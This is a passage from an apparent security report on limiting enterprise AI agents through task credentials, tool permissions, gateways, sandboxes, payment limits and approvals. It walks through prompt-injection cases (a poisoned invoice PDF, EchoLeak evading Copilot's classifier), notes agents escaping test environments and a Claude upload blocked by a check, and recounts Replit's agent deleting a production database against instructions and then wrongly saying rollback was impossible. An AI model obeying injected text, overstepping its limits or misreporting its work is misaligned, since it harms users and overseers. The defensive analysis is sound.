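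A standing service account, which is a permanent account for a piece of software, is the most defensible of these shortcuts because the log at least separates the agent's actions from those of staff. But its permissions have to cover every task the agent might ever perform, and they remain in force when the agent is idle. The account also hides who made a request. A trainee who may not make payments could ask the agent to make one, and the payment system would receive the request from an account that has permission to pay. The insider in the Australian Signals Directorate's scenario exploited the same weakness to get a patching agent to delete firewall logs.

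Some agents aren't started by an employee, such as one that runs every night on a timer. For these, OpenAI lets a task token name the initiating system instead of a person. A company that can't yet build the whole chain can reasonably start by giving each agent its own service account, with narrow permissions and credentials that expire within hours. Agents then no longer share a key or use a person's login, and the company can link their actions to an employee and a task later.

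### The Salesloft Drift thefts

A large theft in 2025 shows the risk of long-lived tokens. Drift is a chat tool for company websites that belongs to Salesloft, a sales software firm. Companies gave Drift OAuth tokens to connect it to their customer records in Salesforce. Salesloft reported in a notice, based on an investigation by the security firm Mandiant, that an intruder had access to its account on the code-hosting service GitHub between March and June 2025. The intruder then got into Drift's cloud environment and took the customers' tokens.

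Google's threat intelligence group reported on 26 August that, from 8 August to at least 18 August, the intruder had used the tokens to export large amounts of data from many companies' Salesforce records. The intruder then searched the data for more credentials, including Amazon cloud keys and passwords. Salesloft and Salesforce revoked Drift's tokens on 20 August. Google later found that the intruder had also used tokens from Drift's email integration to read mail in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts. It advised Drift's customers to treat every token stored in Drift or connected to it as potentially compromised.

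Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, reported that the intruder copied the text of its customer support cases between 12 and 17 August. Some customers had pasted secrets into those cases. Cloudflare found 104 of its own API tokens in the stolen text and replaced them, although it had seen no suspicious use of them.

The intruder stole tokens and used them directly, as a thief could have done with tokens from any other integration. Nobody injected a prompt, and Drift did not exceed a task. The case is therefore evidence about how companies store and limit credentials, but not about whether tying an agent's actions to a person and a task works.

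The Drift breach gives the most support to controls that make a stolen token useless to the thief. Okta reported that someone tried to use a stolen Drift token to reach its Salesforce records and failed, because Okta accepted connections only from approved network addresses. This is one company's account of its own defences, but it is a rare example of a specific control stopping the same attack. NIST recommends a stronger control called Demonstrated Proof-of-Possession, in which the software holding the token signs each request with a private key, so the token alone is not enough. That would have helped Drift's customers only if Salesloft had kept the private keys somewhere the intruder could not reach.

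The case also supports short token lifetimes, but the requirement has to cover refresh tokens as well as access tokens. OAuth services often issue a short-lived access token together with a longer-lived refresh token, which can be used to get new access tokens without asking the user again. Salesloft and Salesforce had to revoke both kinds. If a checklist requires only "short-lived access tokens", a company could comply while a thief with the refresh token kept getting new ones for weeks.

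Google's advice to limit what each connected application may do is sound for the same reason. A chat tool that adds sales leads has no obvious need to export years of support cases. Drift's customers chose their own settings, but neither Google nor Salesloft published a comparison of losses under narrow and broad permissions.

The Drift theft gives little support for requiring a distinct identity for each integration, because Drift already had its own tokens, separate from any employee's login. The separation did help afterwards, because companies could search for Drift's activity and cut off its access without locking out their staff. Tokens issued for each task would have left less to steal, but they would have required a different product, since Drift worked continuously in the background without an employee starting each task.

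Short-lived credentials also concentrate risk in the server that issues them. Help Net Security's *NIST and CISA finalize playbook to stop token theft and forgery* (2026) describes an attack in which foreign actors stole a commercial signing key and used it to forge tokens for government email accounts. They took more than 60,000 emails from one agency. An intruder with such a key can issue new tokens with any name and expiry time. Proof-of-possession does not help either, because the forger can write their own key into the token.

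The final guidance from NIST and CISA covers the protection of signing keys as well as the lifetime and revocation of tokens. It makes cloud providers responsible for protecting the keys, and customers responsible for configuring the service and reviewing permissions. According to MeriTalk's *CISA, NIST Finalize Cloud Identity Token Security Guidelines*, the final version, released on 15 September 2026, adds only high-level considerations for AI.

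### Checking once, or checking every action

A narrow credential is only useful if something checks it at the right moment. The simplest system checks an agent's permissions only when the agent starts, so it misses any later change. Suppose the invoice agent starts at eight in the morning. At ten Maya moves to another department, and at eleven the company blocks a supplier it suspects of fraud. A payment to that supplier at noon would still go through, because the agent is relying on the eight o'clock check. The attacker in the Australian Signals Directorate's support-agent scenario exploited a similarly outdated permission check.

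The Directorate and its partners recommend that a central service approve or deny each request while the agent runs, and that the agent present fresh cryptographic proof before every privileged call. They do not estimate the overhead. The delay depends on the kind of work. If each check takes 50 milliseconds and an agent makes 40 tool calls to process an invoice, the checks add two seconds, which is probably less than the model takes to choose its steps. If an agent makes 10,000 small database lookups, the checks add more than eight minutes.

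A company can avoid most of the delay by letting each system verify the signature on a credential itself, without contacting the central service. However, if someone withdraws a permission, the system will still accept the credential until it expires, which could take up to five minutes for Maya's payment. That is acceptable for looking up a purchase order, but a payment is hard to reverse, so checking with the central service is worth the extra 50 milliseconds.

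The central service can also fail, and the company must then either stop all its agents or let them continue without checks. The agencies advise that agents should stop and refer uncertain cases to a person. This is safer, but an outage in the authorisation server then stops invoice processing too.

Integration work is likely to be a bigger burden than delay. Each system has to recognise the credential, read its details and compare them with the requested action. An older accounting package may accept only a user name and password. The company can put a gateway in front of it that checks the narrow credential and then logs in with a stored password. However, the gateway then holds a powerful standing credential, and the agent can bypass the check if it can reach the accounting package by another route. NIST mentions AuthZEN, a specification that gives software a standard way to request a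 decision from an outside policy service. This reduces custom work where products support it, but someone still has to write the policy.

Asking Maya to approve each step would avoid much of this engineering, but NIST warns against relying too heavily on approvals. An employee who sees forty requests per invoice will soon click "allow" without reading them. NIST compares such fatigue to attacks in which a thief floods someone with sign-in prompts until they accept one.

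A company could check low-risk reads locally and have the central service check every payment, deletion and permission change. It would need to decide which actions belong in each group and review that decision whenever a tool gains new functions.

### A valid credential for the wrong payment

A payment can be fraudulent even when every credential behind it is valid. Suppose an attacker has hidden a line with new bank details in the PDF of invoice 4471, and the agent puts those details in its payment request. Maya did sign in, the software is the real invoice agent, and the invoice is in the queue. If the authorisation server copies the account number from the agent's request, the payment credential will contain the attacker's account, and every later check will succeed.

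If the server takes the account number from the company's supplier records, as in the table, the payment fails because the agent's request no longer matches the credential. Both versions have the same identities and cryptography, so the outcome depends on whether the server compares the request with information that the attacker could not influence, which none of the standards described above can guarantee.

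By the same reasoning, a task token can enforce a purpose only as far as a server can check it. A server can compare an invoice number, an amount or an account with a record, but it has nothing to compare with a phrase like "keep invoice processing running". It also can't rely on the agent's explanation of an action's purpose, because that explanation comes from the same model that read the hidden text. Booth and colleagues asked how an agent might convey the intent of its actions, and how to set minimum permissions when nobody can fully predict which actions it will need. Both questions are hard to answer for open-ended work.

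The log of the fraudulent payment would look routine, with a real employee, a registered agent, an open task and an approved invoice. The logs in the Australian Signals Directorate's procurement scenario also look legitimate. The Directorate adds that detection tools usually learn what normal behaviour looks like, so they may miss an attacker who operates under a trusted identity until a clear anomaly appears. A better identity system does not fix this and may make the false record more convincing.

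The log and the task's credentials can still help the company explain or limit the loss after the first payment has gone. Once the supplier complains that it hasn't been paid, an investigator can find the task, see which account the agent submitted, and look for other payments it made after reading the same PDF. The log also helps to clear Maya, who started the task but did not enter the account number. Because the credentials belong to a single task, the company can withdraw that task's authority without stopping other invoices. OpenAI recommends this kind of narrow revocation.

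Workload identity has a similar limit. SPIRE can confirm that the process came from the registered container, but the same process behaves differently depending on what the model has just read. An attacker who takes over the process also inherits its identity. The agencies recommend proof that the code is unmodified, which would catch a tampered program but not an unmodified agent acting on a malicious invoice.

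### NIST's project on agent identity

NIST has begun to work on these problems but has not yet published a design that companies can copy. Its National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE), which builds example systems from commercial products, issued the concept paper by Booth and colleagues on 5 February 2026 and took comments until 2 April. The paper proposes a project on applying existing identity standards to agents and consists largely of questions. Among other things, Booth and colleagues ask what counts as strong authentication for an agent, how to issue and revoke its keys, how to tie its actions to a person's authorisation, and whether its identity should be fixed or change with each task.

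The paper covers agents inside companies and leaves out external agents from untrusted sources, such as a supplier's agent that contacts Maya's company to chase a payment. Biometric Update's *Traceable evidence will form the basis of AI agents* reports that the NCCoE has since decided to include consumer uses. Those uses are harder to handle because a shop can't control how its customers' agents identify themselves.

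Galluzzo, who leads NIST's digital identity programme and co-wrote the concept paper, counted about 650 emailed responses to it, most with dozens of pages of attachments. He said respondents disagreed over whether to adapt existing standards or replace them, but more wanted to adapt them. This preference is partly about cost, because many companies have already paid for OAuth and single sign-on. Those companies can also start on much of the chain with the tools they have.

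NIST followed the August blog post with a summary of the comments. On 27 October it published ten design principles in *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth and three co-authors, 2026). According to Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*, the principles treat each agent as an accountable identity, distinct from the people it works for and traceable to whoever launched it. An agent's access should be minimal, temporary and revocable. The principles also separate what an agent is allowed to do from what it decides to try, and require a record that the agent cannot alter.

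NIST's principles call for more than identity. According to Biometric Update, they also call for delegation, minimum permissions, a policy kept separate from the agent, and access decisions that follow fixed rules, which together are meant to stop a confused deputy. NIST acknowledges that today's standards and technology do not fully meet every principle, so a supplier that claims complete compliance in 2026 is claiming more than NIST thinks possible.

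The NCCoE plans demonstrations, followed by a practice guide with build details and lessons from its laboratory. The project's web page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, still invites comments and lists a draft project description as a future step. The guide could answer practical questions that the principles leave open, such as how much work it takes to make an ordinary payment system read a task's limits.

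A company that builds the chain before then can test it without waiting for NIST. It can present Maya's payment credential after six minutes, when it has expired, or use it for a different invoice, and the payment system should refuse both. It can also send the credential from another machine, which the payment system should refuse if the company has tied the credential to a key or a network address. Finally, it can ask for a new credential after Maya has lost her permission to pay, and the authorisation server should refuse to issue one. If any of these attempts succeeds, nothing is checking the token's fields, even if it contains all the right ones.

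## How are an agent's data connectors and tools kept within bounds?

Maya's payment credential covers a single invoice, but most connectors let an agent do much more. A customer database connector may let an agent search complaints, edit them, export them in bulk and change which colleagues can see them. A company that approves the connector for searching may also be letting the agent do the other three. OpenAI advises companies to treat each integration as giving the agent capabilities and to judge each action separately, because searching tickets carries less risk than sending messages or administering the service.

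### From tool list to tool call

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a good example because so many connectors use it. In July 2026 the project counted nearly half a billion downloads a month of its main developer kits (Model Context Protocol, 2026), but automated systems often download the same kit repeatedly, so the count is a poor measure of the number of users.

In the Model Context Protocol (MCP), the harness contains a client, and each connected system has an MCP server, a program that offers the system's functions as tools. Suppose Maya's company also runs an agent that answers customer complaints. The exchange below follows *Tools* (2026), a page of the official MCP specification.

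1. The client asks the server which tools it offers, with a request called `tools/list`.
2. The server returns a list. Each tool has a name such as `read_case`, usually a description in ordinary language, and a schema, which defines the inputs it accepts, such as a case number.
3. The harness adds the list to the text the model reads, and the model chooses a tool and proposes the inputs.
4. The client sends the tool's name and inputs to the server in a `tools/call` request.
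5. The server runs the tool and returns the result, which the harness adds to the model's text.

Whoever writes a tool's description can influence whether the model chooses that tool. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warn that agents choose tools with persuasive descriptions more often, and recommend a standard description format without persuasive language. The tool's result in the last step is also text from an outside source, so it can contain injected instructions.

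An MCP server has to enforce permissions when it receives a tool call. The MCP specification requires servers to validate inputs and control access, but only recommends that clients ask a person to confirm sensitive operations. According to the Agentic AI Foundation, the server checks the access token, enforces the token's scopes (named permissions) and applies its own rules. It may also show callers with narrow permissions a shorter list of tools. This keeps unneeded tools away from the model, but the server must still refuse calls to the tools it has hidden.

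A connector can start with more permission than the agent needs. Under the Model Context Protocol's authorisation rules, when a client first asks for a token, it should request the scopes (permissions) that the server specifies. If the server specifies none, the client requests every scope on the server's published list. Developers are supposed to keep that list to the minimum and have clients ask for more as needed. If a developer lists every scope instead, each new client may request them all.

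Servers can also label a tool as read-only or destructive. The maintainers of the Model Context Protocol (2026) call these labels hints, because a tool labeled read-only can still delete files. When a tool has no label, clients should treat it as able to change or destroy data, though not all do. Labels from a company's own servers are useful for deciding when to ask for confirmation. The maintainers recommend network controls or a sandbox to guarantee that a tool cannot leak data.

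### Limits by service, operation and record

| Limit | Example for the complaints agent | What the agent can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Service | It may use the customer database but not payroll | Anything the database connector allows |
| Operation | It may read complaints but not edit, send or administer | Read every customer's complaints |
| Record | It may read only the complaint it is handling | Misuse that customer's data |

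Any company can limit an agent to certain services by not connecting the others. Business software also commonly allows limits on what an agent can do within a service. Gmail and Microsoft 365 have separate permissions for reading and sending mail, and GitHub offers a read-only mode for its MCP tools. MCP's maintainers report that about 17% of users have turned this mode on.

Support for limits by record varies more. Google Drive can limit an application to selected files, and Salesforce applies the sharing rules of the account that a connector signs in with. But Gmail's usual permission to read messages covers the whole mailbox. Anthropic (2026) told NIST in March that an agent that reads email may not need all of it, and an agent that makes payments may not need to pay arbitrary recipients. It described protocol support for such limits as uneven. Where a service lacks a record limit, the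 company can build one into its own MCP server, which it would then have to maintain. The server would reject any case number that doesn't match the agent's current task.

Companies should classify tools by what they can do, because names can mislead. Anthropic describes an agent with no email access that passes on a message by editing the description of a calendar invitation. By letting the agent write to the calendar, the company had unknowingly let it send messages. Administrative tools are easier to judge. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners want companies to prohibit agents from changing their own privileges, so agents should not be given tools that can do this.

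### Inventory, approved list, gateway and review

OpenAI asks companies to keep an inventory of approved capabilities that records each one's owner, its expected effect and the agents that may use it. An entry for the customer database might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Owner | Head of customer support |
| Server | `crm-tools.company.example` |
| Permitted agents | Complaints agent |
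| Approved tools | `find_case`, `read_case` |
| Expected effect | Reads customer records and changes nothing |
| Refused tools | `update_case`, `export_cases` |
| Approved version | 2.3 |
| How to disable it | The security engineer on duty removes the server from the gateway |

The owner decides whether the agent still needs the connector and reviews the supplier's changes. An inventory does not block anything by itself, and it misses connectors that employees have added without telling anyone.

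The next step is to allow only listed tools. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend an approved list of tools and versions that the company regularly verifies, and a registry of trusted third-party components. One reason is "squatting", where an attacker publishes a malicious tool under a name similar to a legitimate one. In MCP, a tool's name need only be unique within its own server, so two servers can both offer `search`, and the servers may also share a name. The list should therefore identify each tool by its name and a server address that the company has verified.

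Approving a version works best for software that a company installs itself. Anthropic points out that a locally installed tool stays at a version the user can inspect, whereas the operator of a remote tool can change its behaviour after approval. To detect some of these changes, a company can compute a fingerprint, a short code derived from the tool's description and schema, and block the tool if the fingerprint changes. However, the fingerprint stays the same if the operator changes only the tool's code. Anthropic considers curation by trusted parties the main defence today. It maintains a directory of reviewed connectors and advises testing any others in a sandbox before connecting them to real data.

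A gateway, which is a server between the agent and its tools, enforces the approved list by refusing any call that isn't on it. Since July 2026, MCP requests sent over the web have carried the tool's name in a header, a labelled line ahead of the main content, so a gateway can refuse a call without reading the rest. A developer can also have the client copy selected inputs, such as a customer's region, into headers, and a gateway could then allow only European cases. The specification advises against copying passwords or personal data, because network equipment can read headers. If a gateway relies on headers, someone also needs to check that they match the request, or a call labelled `read_case` might run `export_cases`.

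The gateway can only block calls that pass through it. An agent with a command line and open network access could contact a service directly, and OpenAI warns that this combination can bypass higher-level controls.

The last step is to review a connector again when it changes. Suppose an update to the database connector adds a tool, `forward_case`, that emails a complaint to any address. OpenAI recommends blocking new actions until the connector's owner has reviewed them. A gateway that allows only listed tools would block `forward_case` automatically, while one that blocks only banned tools would let it through.

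A change to an approved tool is harder to catch. If `read_case` gains an optional input called `copy_to`, a gateway that checks only names will allow it because the name stays the same. OpenAI treats meaningful schema changes as relevant to security. The fingerprint would catch this one, but it would also flag a supplier's trivial rewording, and an owner who gets such alerts every week may start approving them unread. The company could check wording changes quickly and keep the full review for new actions and inputs. It shouldn't skip the quick check, because the wording affects which tool the model chooses.

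Companies should not rely on the agent's own software to notice changes to its tools. MCP servers should notify subscribed clients when their tool list changes, but a user on the forum of Cursor, a coding tool, reported that neither Cursor nor Anthropic's Claude Code refreshed its list during a session after such a notice. This is only one user's report. A gateway can avoid the problem by regularly fetching the list and comparing it with the approved entry.

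### Three acceptable tools in one agent

A company can follow all these steps and still approve a dangerous combination of tools. Suppose the complaints agent needs to read customer records, look up parcels on couriers' websites and send email. Each capability is acceptable alone. An agent that could only read records could not send them out. An agent that could only read websites might be misled by hidden text, and one that could only send email might embarrass the company, but neither would have confidential data to disclose.

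If an agent can read web pages, look up customer records and send email, a hidden instruction on a web page could lead it to email other customers' records to a stranger. Each call would use an approved tool, so the gateway would allow it. Willison (2025) calls this combination of private data, untrusted content and a way to send data out the "lethal trifecta". MCP's maintainers add that people routinely combine tools from several servers, so the risk depends on everything available in a session, not on one server alone.

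Removing the email tool may not be enough, because to read a web page the agent sends an address to an outside server, and that address can contain data. Removing the web tool may not be enough either, because the complaints come from outsiders and may contain hidden instructions.

One remedy is to divide the work between two agents. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend separate roles such as "Reader" and "Actuator", with clear boundaries between them. One agent could read courier sites without access to customer records, while another handles the records and the email. However, Anthropic warns that an agent is likely to trust text from another agent more than raw outside data, so a hidden instruction could seem more credible when the first agent passes it on. The company can reduce this risk by letting the first agent return only a date and a parcel status from a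 fixed list.

The harness could also change the rules during a session, blocking email or requiring a person to approve it once the agent has read outside content. This suits an agent that rarely reads such content, but almost every complaint contains outside text, so staff would have to approve almost every reply.

For complaints, limiting access by record is probably more practical. The agent could read only the records of the customer whose complaint it is handling, and reply only to the address on file. An attacker who wrote in would then get only their own data. A malicious courier page could still make the agent send that customer false information, but it could not expose the rest of the database.

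Tools that read data can reveal restricted information when combined, even when no outsider is involved. In another of Anthropic's examples, an agent barred from the personnel system works out employees' salaries from budget documents, public information and offer letters in shared storage, all of which it has permission to read.

### How the checking grows

OpenAI wants tests of combinations of capabilities to be "first-class security tests", but the number of combinations grows quickly. An agent with 20 capabilities has 190 pairs and 1,140 triples, which would take about 111 hours to check at five minutes each. Adding one more capability creates another 20 pairs and 190 triples, which would take 17.5 hours, so reviewing an update that adds an action also involves checking how that action combines with existing capabilities.

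These figures ignore order, which matters because an agent that sends its email before it reads a web page can't be tricked by that page into changing the email. Counting each order separately gives 6,840 triples.

A team can shorten the work by asking whether each capability reads private data, whether it brings in outside content, and whether it can send anything out. For 20 capabilities, that makes 60 answers. If six read private data, five others bring in outside content and four others can send data out, then 6 × 5 × 4 = 120 combinations of three capabilities have all three properties, and a simple program can list them. Some capabilities, such as reading a mailbox, have two of the properties and need only one other capability to supply the third.

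The company has to answer these questions itself. The current labels in the Model Context Protocol (MCP) include one for tools that deal with the outside world, but none for tools that read private data. MCP's interest group for labels is considering six proposals for changes.

The three questions also address only data theft. They don't cover an agent that can both create a supplier and pay an invoice, and so could pay an invented company. Accountants have long given these duties to different people, so a company's existing rules on separating duties are a good source of further pairs to forbid. Giving each agent fewer tools also helps, because it leaves fewer combinations to check. Eight capabilities make only 28 pairs and 56 triples, which a team could check in a day.

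### EchoLeak

A flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot showed in 2025 that a single product can have all three properties. Copilot answers employees' questions by searching company content, such as emails and documents, and adding relevant passages to the text its model reads. Researchers at the security firm Aim Security found that an outsider could exploit this by emailing an employee, who did not have to click anything. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that their demonstration made Copilot retrieve data from beyond that email and include it in a request that an attacker could observe.

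Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot* reported that an attacker could extract any data in Copilot's context, meaning the text the model was working on at the time. The system failed to keep an outsider's text separate from the company's confidential content. The file permissions did not fail in the usual sense, because Copilot had permission to read that data. TechRepublic's *First Known Zero-Click AI Exploit* quoted the researchers as saying that an "underprivileged email" should not be able to relate to privileged data.

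Microsoft described the flaw more narrowly, as "AI command injection" that let an unauthorised attacker disclose information over a network. Aim Labs attributed it to design weaknesses typical of assistants that retrieve company content. If Aim Labs is right, fixing this one flaw does not remove the wider problem. Willison said at the time that he had already seen similar attacks on about a dozen products, which supports Aim Labs' view.

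Aim Labs told Microsoft about EchoLeak in January 2025. Microsoft fixed it in May, and Aim Labs published its findings on 11 June. Microsoft rated the flaw's severity at 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database rated it 7.5. The Hacker News' *Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Exposes Microsoft 365 Copilot Data Without User Interaction* reported no evidence of malicious use, and Microsoft knew of no attacks on customers. EchoLeak is therefore evidence that such an attack was possible, but not that anyone lost data.

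Several checklist items would probably have made no difference. Companies had deliberately adopted Copilot, so it would have been in their inventories and on their approved lists, and a gateway that refuses unknown tools would not have blocked it. Approving a version would not have helped either, because Microsoft runs Copilot as a service. The flaw's record in the GCVE vulnerability database lists no version number. Microsoft had to make the repair, and customers had nothing to install.

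The attack evaded Microsoft's classifier for injected instructions and then got around its removal of links, according to *EchoLeak*, Reddy and Gujral's case study of the flaw. Limiting which records Copilot could retrieve, for example by excluding merger plans or medical files, would have reduced the harm, because Copilot cannot leak a document it can't retrieve. Keeping outsiders' emails out of answers that draw on confidential files would have addressed the cause more directly, but would have made the assistant less useful. Blocking unapproved outside destinations might have stopped the data leaving, but only if the block covered the route Copilot used.

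Testing combinations could have revealed the general danger, since Copilot plainly read both outsiders' emails and confidential files, but finding how data could get out would have been harder. OWASP (2025) gives EchoLeak as an example of goal hijacking, while Microsoft's summary of OWASP's list puts unsafe chaining of legitimate tools under a separate risk, tool misuse. A team that studied only tool misuse could therefore miss the case. Checking only Copilot's listed tools could also miss the route, because the data left through the way Copilot displayed or requested content, not through a messaging tool. Before buying a similar assistant, a company should ask the supplier to list every way its output can reach an outside server, including links and images that load automatically.

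## How are outbound traffic and consequential actions limited?

A company can limit what an agent sends out, and what it changes in other systems, at five points: the environment where the agent runs, the list of addresses it can contact, a proxy that reads its traffic, the system that carries out the action, and a person who approves it. OpenAI recommends placing each control as close as possible to the effect it limits. The payment system, for example, should enforce the payment limit.

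### An isolated environment

An isolated environment, or sandbox, restricts the files, processes and network connections available to an agent. Suppose a hidden instruction in a PDF makes the invoice agent write and run a script that deletes every file it can find. If the agent runs in a container that holds only the day's invoices, the script deletes those invoices. If it runs on Maya's laptop under her account, the script also deletes her own files and perhaps the shared folders she can open.

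The container does not limit what the agent does through its connectors. A payment system receives the same fraudulent request whether it comes from a container or a laptop.

In IT Brew's *7 tried-and-true controls for agentic AI*, Gartner analyst Meghan Hollis says that companies can build a sandbox from ordinary network segmentation and firewall rules, without a dedicated product. She advises checking the sandbox for open ports and back doors. This is sensible because agents at AI laboratories have found ways out of their test environments.

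Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls sandboxing "safe but high-maintenance" because someone has to configure each new capability, and anything that needs the network or the host machine breaks the isolation. A machine with no connections would be safest, but an invoice agent on it couldn't make payments. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend keeping high-risk agents in separate domains and denying agents write access to logs, which keeps the logs intact even if an agent deletes everything it can.

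### A list of permitted destinations

A company can block all traffic from an agent by default and allow only the connections the agent needs. Aaron Beardslee of the security company Securonix told IT Brew that his agents can reach only specific ports on specific targets. GitHub (2025) uses a firewall to limit its Copilot coding agent's internet access by default. A recommended list of allowed addresses lets the agent download the software packages it needs. Customers can add addresses, drop the recommended list or turn the firewall off. When the firewall blocks a request, GitHub adds a warning to the agent's proposed code change that gives the blocked address and the command that tried to reach it.

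A list of permitted destinations stops an agent from sending data to an attacker's server, but not from putting data in the wrong place on a permitted site. A code-hosting site that supplies a coding agent's software libraries may also have public pages where anyone can post. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a near miss inside the company. When an upload to an internal drive failed, Claude tried to publish the same report on a public code-sharing site, and a separate automated check blocked it. A destination list would have blocked the attempt only if it excluded that site, which is hard to do when programmers use such sites every day. Anthropic's check now looks up whether the destination of a code upload is public, private or trusted.

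Email poses the same problem. An invoice agent that is allowed to contact the company's mail server can email any address unless the server restricts recipients.

A list of allowed addresses may also not cover tools that run outside the isolated environment. GitHub states that its firewall applies to processes the agent starts through its command-line tool, but not to MCP servers or to programs that run during set-up. If an MCP server can fetch any web page, the agent can use it to reach addresses the firewall would block. A company should therefore try to reach an unlisted address from the agent's command line and through each connected tool, and check that every attempt fails.

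### A proxy that inspects traffic

A proxy is a server that relays the agent's requests. It can read a request's contents as well as its address, so it can allow downloads from a code-hosting site while blocking uploads, or hold back a message that contains a customer's bank details. Most web traffic is encrypted, so the proxy has to decrypt it before reading the contents. This gives the proxy access to the company's secrets, so it needs strong protection.

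At a conference on 21 October 2026, Felipe Fernandez of Fortinet's US government business described a gateway that monitors an agent's inputs and outputs and can interrupt its access to a resource (MeriTalk, 2026). Fortinet sells network security products. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners ask for data loss prevention software tuned to how agents behave. This software looks for confidential material in outgoing traffic.

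This software works best on material with a recognisable form, such as a card number. An agent that can write code can compress a customer list or split it across many small requests, and a summary of a merger plan may contain no recognisable string. Anthropic tested a related control, a model that reviews an agent's commands before they run, on 1,000 artificial attempts to steal data, many of them disguised, and it missed 5.7%. Because that model examines commands rather than network traffic, the figure is only a rough guide to what a proxy would miss.

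A proxy can also sort tool calls by their consequences. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) describes a proxy for MCP that uses a model to label each tool by what it can do, such as spending money or deleting something. On 100 tools not used to refine the proxy, its main label matched the human reviewers' label for 90%, and its full set of action labels matched theirs for 69%. Yan deliberately included ambiguous tools, so the proxy might do better on an ordinary selection. But it labels a tool from its name, description and input format without reading the inputs of a particular call, so it treats a $9 payment and a $9,000 payment alike.

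### Limits in the system that acts

The payment system can check the amount of each payment. Suppose a small company's system refuses anything above $1,000, and a hijacked agent submits thirty payments of $900 between 11 p.m. and 1 a.m., half of them before midnight. Each payment is within the limit, so $27,000 leaves the account. The company also needs a cumulative limit, and the loss depends on whether that limit resets at midnight or applies to any 24-hour period.

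| Limits in force | Payments accepted | Money paid |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 per payment | 30 | $27,000 |
| $1,000 per payment and $5,000 per calendar day | 10 | $9,000 |
| $1,000 per payment and $5,000 in any 24 hours | 5 | $4,500 |
| As above, and only to accounts in the supplier records | None to a new account, or 5 to existing suppliers | $0 or $4,500 |

The calendar-day limit lets twice as much through as the 24-hour limit because it resets at midnight, halfway through the attack.

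The payment system should keep the running total itself. If each agent's harness keeps its own, three agents can spend $4,500 each, and restarting a harness may set its total back to zero. The payment system also has to add each payment to the total when it accepts the request. If it waits for the bank's confirmation, thirty requests that arrive together could all be approved against a total of zero.

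A cumulative limit caps the loss in each period, so the total loss depends on how soon someone notices. At $4,500 a day, a fraud that runs for ten days costs $45,000. A lower limit would reduce the loss but delay more legitimate invoices. The company's records are a good starting point for setting the limit. If the agent normally pays $3,000 a day, a limit of $5,000 leaves room for busy days.

Other systems can enforce similar limits. A mail server can cap the number of outside recipients per hour, and a code repository can reject changes that a second person hasn't reviewed. A database can keep deleted records for thirty days so that deletions can be undone.

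However, a $600 subscription renewal would still pass every limit in the table if the vendor was already in the supplier records.

### Replit's coding agent

Instructions alone can do little to enforce limits on an AI agent. In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of the software entrepreneurs' community SaaStr and a Replit customer, reported that Replit's coding agent had deleted his production database, the live one that his application used. The agent builds software from requests in ordinary language. According to The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025), Lemkin had told it not to change any code without permission. SFist (2025) reported that it had also disregarded an instruction to "always show all proposed changes before implementing". Lemkin wrote that the deletion happened during a code freeze, a period when nobody should change the software.

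Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed in a 20 July post, which LatestLY reproduced, that an agent "in development" had deleted data from the production database. He called this unacceptable and said it "should never be possible". He also said Replit had begun to separate development and production databases automatically, "to prevent this categorically". Fortune (2025) reported that Replit was also improving its rollback system and developing a planning-only mode, in which customers could work with the agent without risking live code.

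Lemkin gave the agent text instructions to make no changes during the freeze and to show him each change beforehand. Masad's reply implies that the system did not stop an agent doing development work from deleting live data. The system does not seem to have enforced the freeze either, since Tom's Hardware took Masad's response to mean that a freeze would actually hold in future.

Separate databases would have protected the live data, provided the agent had no credential for the production database. This protection is much stronger than a better-worded instruction because it doesn't depend on how the model interprets its instructions. A planning-only mode is equally strong if the software prevents the agent from making changes, but weak if it only tells the agent not to. A list of permitted destinations would probably not have helped, because the agent evidently had a working connection to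 the database.

The agent also told Lemkin that a rollback was impossible, but he later posted that it had worked. A company should therefore test its backups in advance and not rely on an agent's account of what can be recovered. The agent's explanation that it had "panicked" is also poor evidence of the cause, because a model can produce a plausible explanation whether or not it is true.

### Who decides when to ask, and what the approver sees

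Lemkin wanted to approve changes but had to rely on the agent to ask him. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners advise that a system's designers or operators, not the agent, decide when human approval is needed. They want approval wherever a mistake would have serious consequences, such as for system resets, outbound network traffic and the deletion of critical records. A request to delete logs should be quarantined until a person reviews it. They accept approval by several agents when the stakes are moderate, but want a person's approval in addition when the stakes are high.

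People who approve an agent's actions need to know what those actions will do. OpenAI asks companies to show reviewers the proposed effect, the affected resource and the destination, not just the name of a familiar service. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 reports, users had let the agent act without asking. In 31, they had approved a prompt that gave them too little information, and some reports involved both problems. For example, approving a prompt to run `python3 setup.py` permits whatever code that file contains, even though the command looks routine.

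A prompt that asks only "Allow the payment tool?" has the same weakness. For a payment of $900, the supervisor needs to see:

- the payee and the bank account, and whether the account matches the supplier records
- the invoice, the amount and the total paid so far that day
- whether the payment creates a new commitment, such as a contract
- whether the company can reverse the payment, and until when.

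These details should come from the payment system and the supplier records, not from the agent. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) also recommends making consequences and reversibility clearer, based on interviews with 18 software practitioners and a survey of 115. It recommends letting users reject an entire approach as well as a single action. Otherwise, a supervisor might refuse one payment and then be asked to approve the same purchase by another route.

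### How often people say yes

Most of the evidence on how people respond to permission requests concerns coding agents. Anthropic published usage data and an experiment in August 2026. Yan ran a simulation with people from outside the software industry. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed developers.

| Source | Design | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, usage data | Responses to prompts in Claude Code, its coding agent | Users approved 97% of permission prompts |
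| Anthropic, experiment | 1,053 paid testers; in each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one prompt | Testers refused 13.6% of the dangerous commands |
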